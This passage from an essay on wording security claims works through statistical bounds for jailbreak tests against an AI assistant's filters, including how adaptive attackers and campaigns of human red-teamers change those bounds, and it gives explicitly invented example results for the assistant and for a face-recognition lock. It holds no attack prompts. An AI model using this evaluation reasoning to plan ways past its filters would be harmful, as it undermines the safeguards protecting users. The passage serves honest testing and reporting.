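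(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is about 1%, because if more than 1% of the prompts in the collection worked, a random sample of 300 would miss all of them less than 5% of the time. For other large samples, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of attempts, so 3,000 failures in a row would lower it to about 0.1%.

The 1% bound assumes that the 300 prompts give independent results. If they were 30 rewordings of each of ten basic tricks, and all versions of a trick always succeeded or failed together, the testers would have only ten independent results, and the bound would be 26%. Missed jailbreaks also raise the bound. If an automated judge misses a fifth of successful jailbreaks, the bound for 300 independent attempts rises from 1% to about 1.2%.

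A system may not stay protected for long even if each randomly drawn prompt has only a 1% chance of breaking it. An attacker who draws 300 such prompts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

The calculation also doesn't apply to an attacker who learns from each attempt. Someone who tries 300 random codes on a four-digit lock will probably fail, because each code has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, and the upper bound of 1% is correct for random guesses. But if the lock clicks whenever a single digit is right, an attacker who listens can find the digits one at a time and open it in at most 40 attempts. Similarly, one of the Go attackers described earlier lost all 50 games against a patched KataGo, which gives an upper bound of about 6% on its win rate, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the same network.

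Testers can still calculate a bound for adaptive attackers if they count whole campaigns instead of single attempts. Suppose 20 people each spend 40 hours attacking a system, learning as they go but sharing nothing, and all of them fail. The upper bound on their success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%, and it applies to people of similar skill with the same amount of time. It would not cover a stronger team, or one with 400 hours. For a buyer worried about determined attackers, the 14% is more relevant than a result from 300 prompts, though the larger sample may look more impressive.

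With invented results, a full version could read:

> In September 2026, testers tried to get detailed instructions for making illegal weapons from version 3.1 of the assistant, with its filters switched on. None of 300 prompts, drawn at random from 20,000 known jailbreaks, succeeded (95% upper bound: 1%). Without the filters, 123 succeeded (41%). The developer may have trained the filters on some of these prompts. Separately, 20 experienced testers spent 40 hours each developing attacks without access to the model's parameters. None succeeded (95% upper bound: 14% for similar testers with the same time). The filters wrongly refused 6 of 1,000 harmless requests (0.6%; 95% interval: 0.2% to 1.3%) and increased computing costs by 5%. Nobody tested prompts in languages other than English, longer campaigns or other kinds of harm.

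### "Secure and reliable"

These are two properties, and each needs its own result. For a face-recognition door lock, "secure" might mean that photographs do not open it, that strangers do not open it with their own faces, or that nobody can break into its software. "Reliable" might mean that it recognises residents, or simply that it doesn't crash. The lock in this example is also invented:

> In August 2026, testers tried version 5.2 of the lock's software with 600 adult volunteers, indoors and in good light. For each volunteer, they made one attempt to fool the lock with a printed photo, or with a video on a phone or tablet. The lock opened 9 times (1.5%; 95% interval: 0.7% to 2.8%), compared with 24 times (4%) for version 5.1. The testers did not adapt their attempts after failures. Each volunteer then tried to open the lock in person, and it turned away 12 of them (2%; 95% interval: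 1.0% to 3.5%): 7 of the 300 women and 5 of the 300 men. The liveness check adds 0.4 seconds. Nobody tested masks, attempts by strangers using their own faces, poor light, attacks on the software or differences between ethnic groups.

The figures for women and men do not justify a claim of equal performance or "zero gender bias", even though they look similar. The observed difference is 0.7 percentage points, but with so few rejections, the true rate for women could be almost three points higher than the rate for men, or more than one point lower. A seller could specify in advance the largest difference it considers acceptable, then test enough people to rule out anything larger.

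### A headline for people who read nothing else

One objection is that few customers will read a paragraph like these, and a seller who writes one may lose business to a competitor who writes "secure and reliable". Sellers can also use the qualifications to hide a bad result in small print. Cullen and colleagues worry that companies will hear "guarantee" and drop their other defences. That worry applies here too, because those companies would probably not read the conditions.

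A short headline that names the property and its most important limit can answer much of this objection, with the full statement directly beneath it:

| Loose claim | Headline |
|---|---|
| Certified robust | Correct on 49% of test photos, with proof against very small changes |
| No jailbreak found | Blocked all 300 known jailbreaks tested, but new attacks may work |
| Secure and reliable | Photos and videos opened it in 9 of 600 tries; it turned away 12 of 600 users |

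The headline has to be accurate on its own. Ferguson cites an FTC policy that makes a seller liable if an advertisement has more than one meaning to reasonable consumers and one of those meanings is false. "Cannot be fooled" followed by a list of exceptions would be risky, because the list contradicts the headline instead of adding detail.

No headline has room for every limit, so the seller has to choose the one most likely to change a buyer's decision. For the lock, that is probably how often a photograph opens it, and for the jailbreak test, it is that attackers can adapt. A seller could check the choice by showing the headline to a few potential customers and asking what the product would protect them against. If they name an attack that nobody tested, the headline needs rewriting.
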